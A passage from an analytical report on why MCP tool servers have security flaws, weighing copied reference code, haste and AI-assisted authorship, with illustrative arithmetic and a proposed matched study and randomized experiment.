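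An and colleagues removed such duplicates from their sample, but their method only catches nearly identical copies. If a developer pastes one unsafe function from a reference server into a different program, the audit counts it as a new mistake. The thousands of forks of Anthropic's SQLite server are a likely source of such code, although nobody seems to have traced how many tool servers descend from it.

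An AI assistant can also copy flawed code. The models in Compagna's tests reproduced fixes from their training data, occasionally including typos, and they could reproduce a flawed example in the same way. In that case, the mistake would come from a reference server, and whether a person or a model wrote the new server would not explain it.

Some developers generate their tool code by giving a program a formal description of a web service, from which it produces one tool for each operation. A mistake in the generator would appear in every server it made. These servers mainly forward requests, so they probably make few shell calls and have more trouble with excessive permissions, for instance if the generator turns every "delete" operation into a tool. No audit in the earlier comparison gives a separate rate for generated servers, so this remains a guess.

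### Hurried and inexperienced authors

The main evidence for haste is how quickly tool servers have multiplied. Padilla reports that twelve months after Anthropic published MCP, registries were reporting more than 21,000 publicly reachable servers, and new packages were appearing all the time. *When MCP Servers Attack* adds that MCP servers lack the standard review of mature software ecosystems, which is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure it. The paper also found that an attacker can generate large numbers of malicious servers at almost no cost. If servers can be produced this easily, their number isn't a good guide to how many people are writing them or how much time each author takes.

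Experienced developers make these mistakes too, as in Anthropic's own Git and filesystem servers. Beginners may still make more of them, but these cases aren't enough to tell, because security researchers prefer to examine well-known projects.

Shi and colleagues' repair data are a better reason to doubt that haste fully explains the rates. The maintainers had a specific warning and time to act on it, but about one repair in ten still failed.

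The effects of haste and AI assistance are also hard to separate. *Securing AI-Generated Code* cites research by Ji and colleagues on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. They found that developers skip critical review of generated code and rate it as more secure than code written by people, despite evidence to the contrary. If so, an author may ship a flaw in generated code that they would have caught in a colleague's work.

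### How much authorship could explain

No published study appears to compare flaw rates in human-written and AI-generated tool servers. Sun and colleagues, for example, didn't report whether a person or an AI assistant had written the faulty code they found. The idea that AI-generated code explains the rates is therefore an inference from tests on other kinds of software.

Some arithmetic shows what the inference could and couldn't support. Suppose that AI assistants write 60% of tool servers and that 12% of those have a certain flaw, against 8% of the servers that people write. All of these numbers are invented, though the first isn't far-fetched. Veracode estimates that AI writes about half of the committed code in organisations that have adopted it. The overall rate is then

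0.6 × 12% + 0.4 × 8% = 10.4%.

If the assistants' code became as safe as the people's, the rate would fall from 10.4% to 8%. AI authorship would therefore account for less than a quarter of the flawed servers, even though AI-written servers were 1.5 times as likely to have the flaw. For AI authorship to account for half of the flawed servers, with AI still writing 60% of all servers, an AI-written server would have to be about 2.7 times as likely to have the flaw as one written by a person. None of the tests described here measures that ratio for tool servers. Of the two experiments with human control groups, one found a ratio above one and the other found a ratio below one.

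Even a real difference between 12% and 8% might have nothing to do with who wrote the code. Suppose that 16% of servers that run commands or open files have the flaw, compared with 4% of all others, whether a person or an AI wrote them. If two thirds of AI-written servers are the risky kind, but only one third of the rest are, the overall rates will be 12% and 8%. Making the assistants' code as safe as human code would then remove no flaws, because the two are already equally safe for the same kind of server. If people instead gave assistants the simple servers and wrote the difficult ones themselves, the comparison could hide a real weakness in AI-written code.

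Researchers could sort servers by author using the commit history, the log of changes that Git keeps. Some coding assistants end the message that accompanies a change with a trailer, a line naming the assistant as co-author. But a developer can delete the trailer, and pasting code from a chat window doesn't add one. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 servers are AI-written, that the rates above apply, and that only half of the 600 carry a trailer. The group without trailers would then contain 300 AI-written servers and 400 others, and about 9.7% of it would be flawed. Researchers comparing the two groups would find a gap of 2.3 points, although the true gap is 4.

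A comparison over time wouldn't help much either. Anthropic released MCP two years after ChatGPT, so there are no tool servers from before AI assistants.

### A study that could settle it

A matched study would pair each AI-written tool server with a human-written one that is similar in everything else that might affect the flaw rate. Researchers could start from a large existing collection, such as the servers that An and colleagues got running, and remove the copies. They would use commit trailers to label each server as AI-written or human-written, then ask a sample of maintainers how they wrote the code and estimate from their answers how many labels were wrong.

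Researchers comparing servers written with and without AI assistants should, most importantly, match them by what their tools do. Shi and colleagues' categories (web access, databases, files and terminal commands) would be a good start, together with the programming language, the number of tools and the software kit or template. Matching the maintainers' previous records on GitHub would also help to separate the effect of inexperience from that of using an assistant. The testers shouldn't know which group each server belongs to, and should count only flaws that they manage to exploit. A scanner would be a poor substitute, because its rules might suit the style of assistant-written code better than that of human-written code, which would produce a false difference between the groups.

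The number of servers a study needs depends on how common the flaws are. To detect a difference between 12% and 8%, with the usual 80% chance of finding it and a 5% risk of a false alarm, researchers need about 880 servers in each group. If the real rates are closer to the 0.27% that Sun and colleagues' method found, telling 0.3% from 0.2% would take about 39,000 servers per group, nearly as many as they had in total. A study of rare flaws would therefore have to concentrate on servers with risky tools.

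An experiment would give a clearer answer about causes, because researchers would decide who gets an AI assistant. They could ask programmers to write the same small server, with one tool that tests a network address, one that shows the changes on a Git branch and one that opens notes from a folder. Half the programmers, chosen at random, would work with an assistant. Within each half, some would start from a reference server with a known flaw and others from an empty folder. Some in each half would also have an hour, and others a day. The researchers would send every finished server the same attack strings.

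If the programmers with assistants did worse under otherwise equal conditions, AI-generated code would be part of the explanation. A gap between the one-hour and one-day groups would point to haste, and a gap between the two starting points to copying. If the groups did about equally well but the Git tool failed much more often than the notes tool, the job itself would be the main cause. The study would need both beginners and experts, because an assistant might improve a beginner's code but worsen that of an expert who stops checking. Experienced programmers' time would be the main expense. Repeating the AI side for each new model would be cheap, and would show whether the best 2026 models, which wrote safer code in SusVibes, also write safer tool servers.
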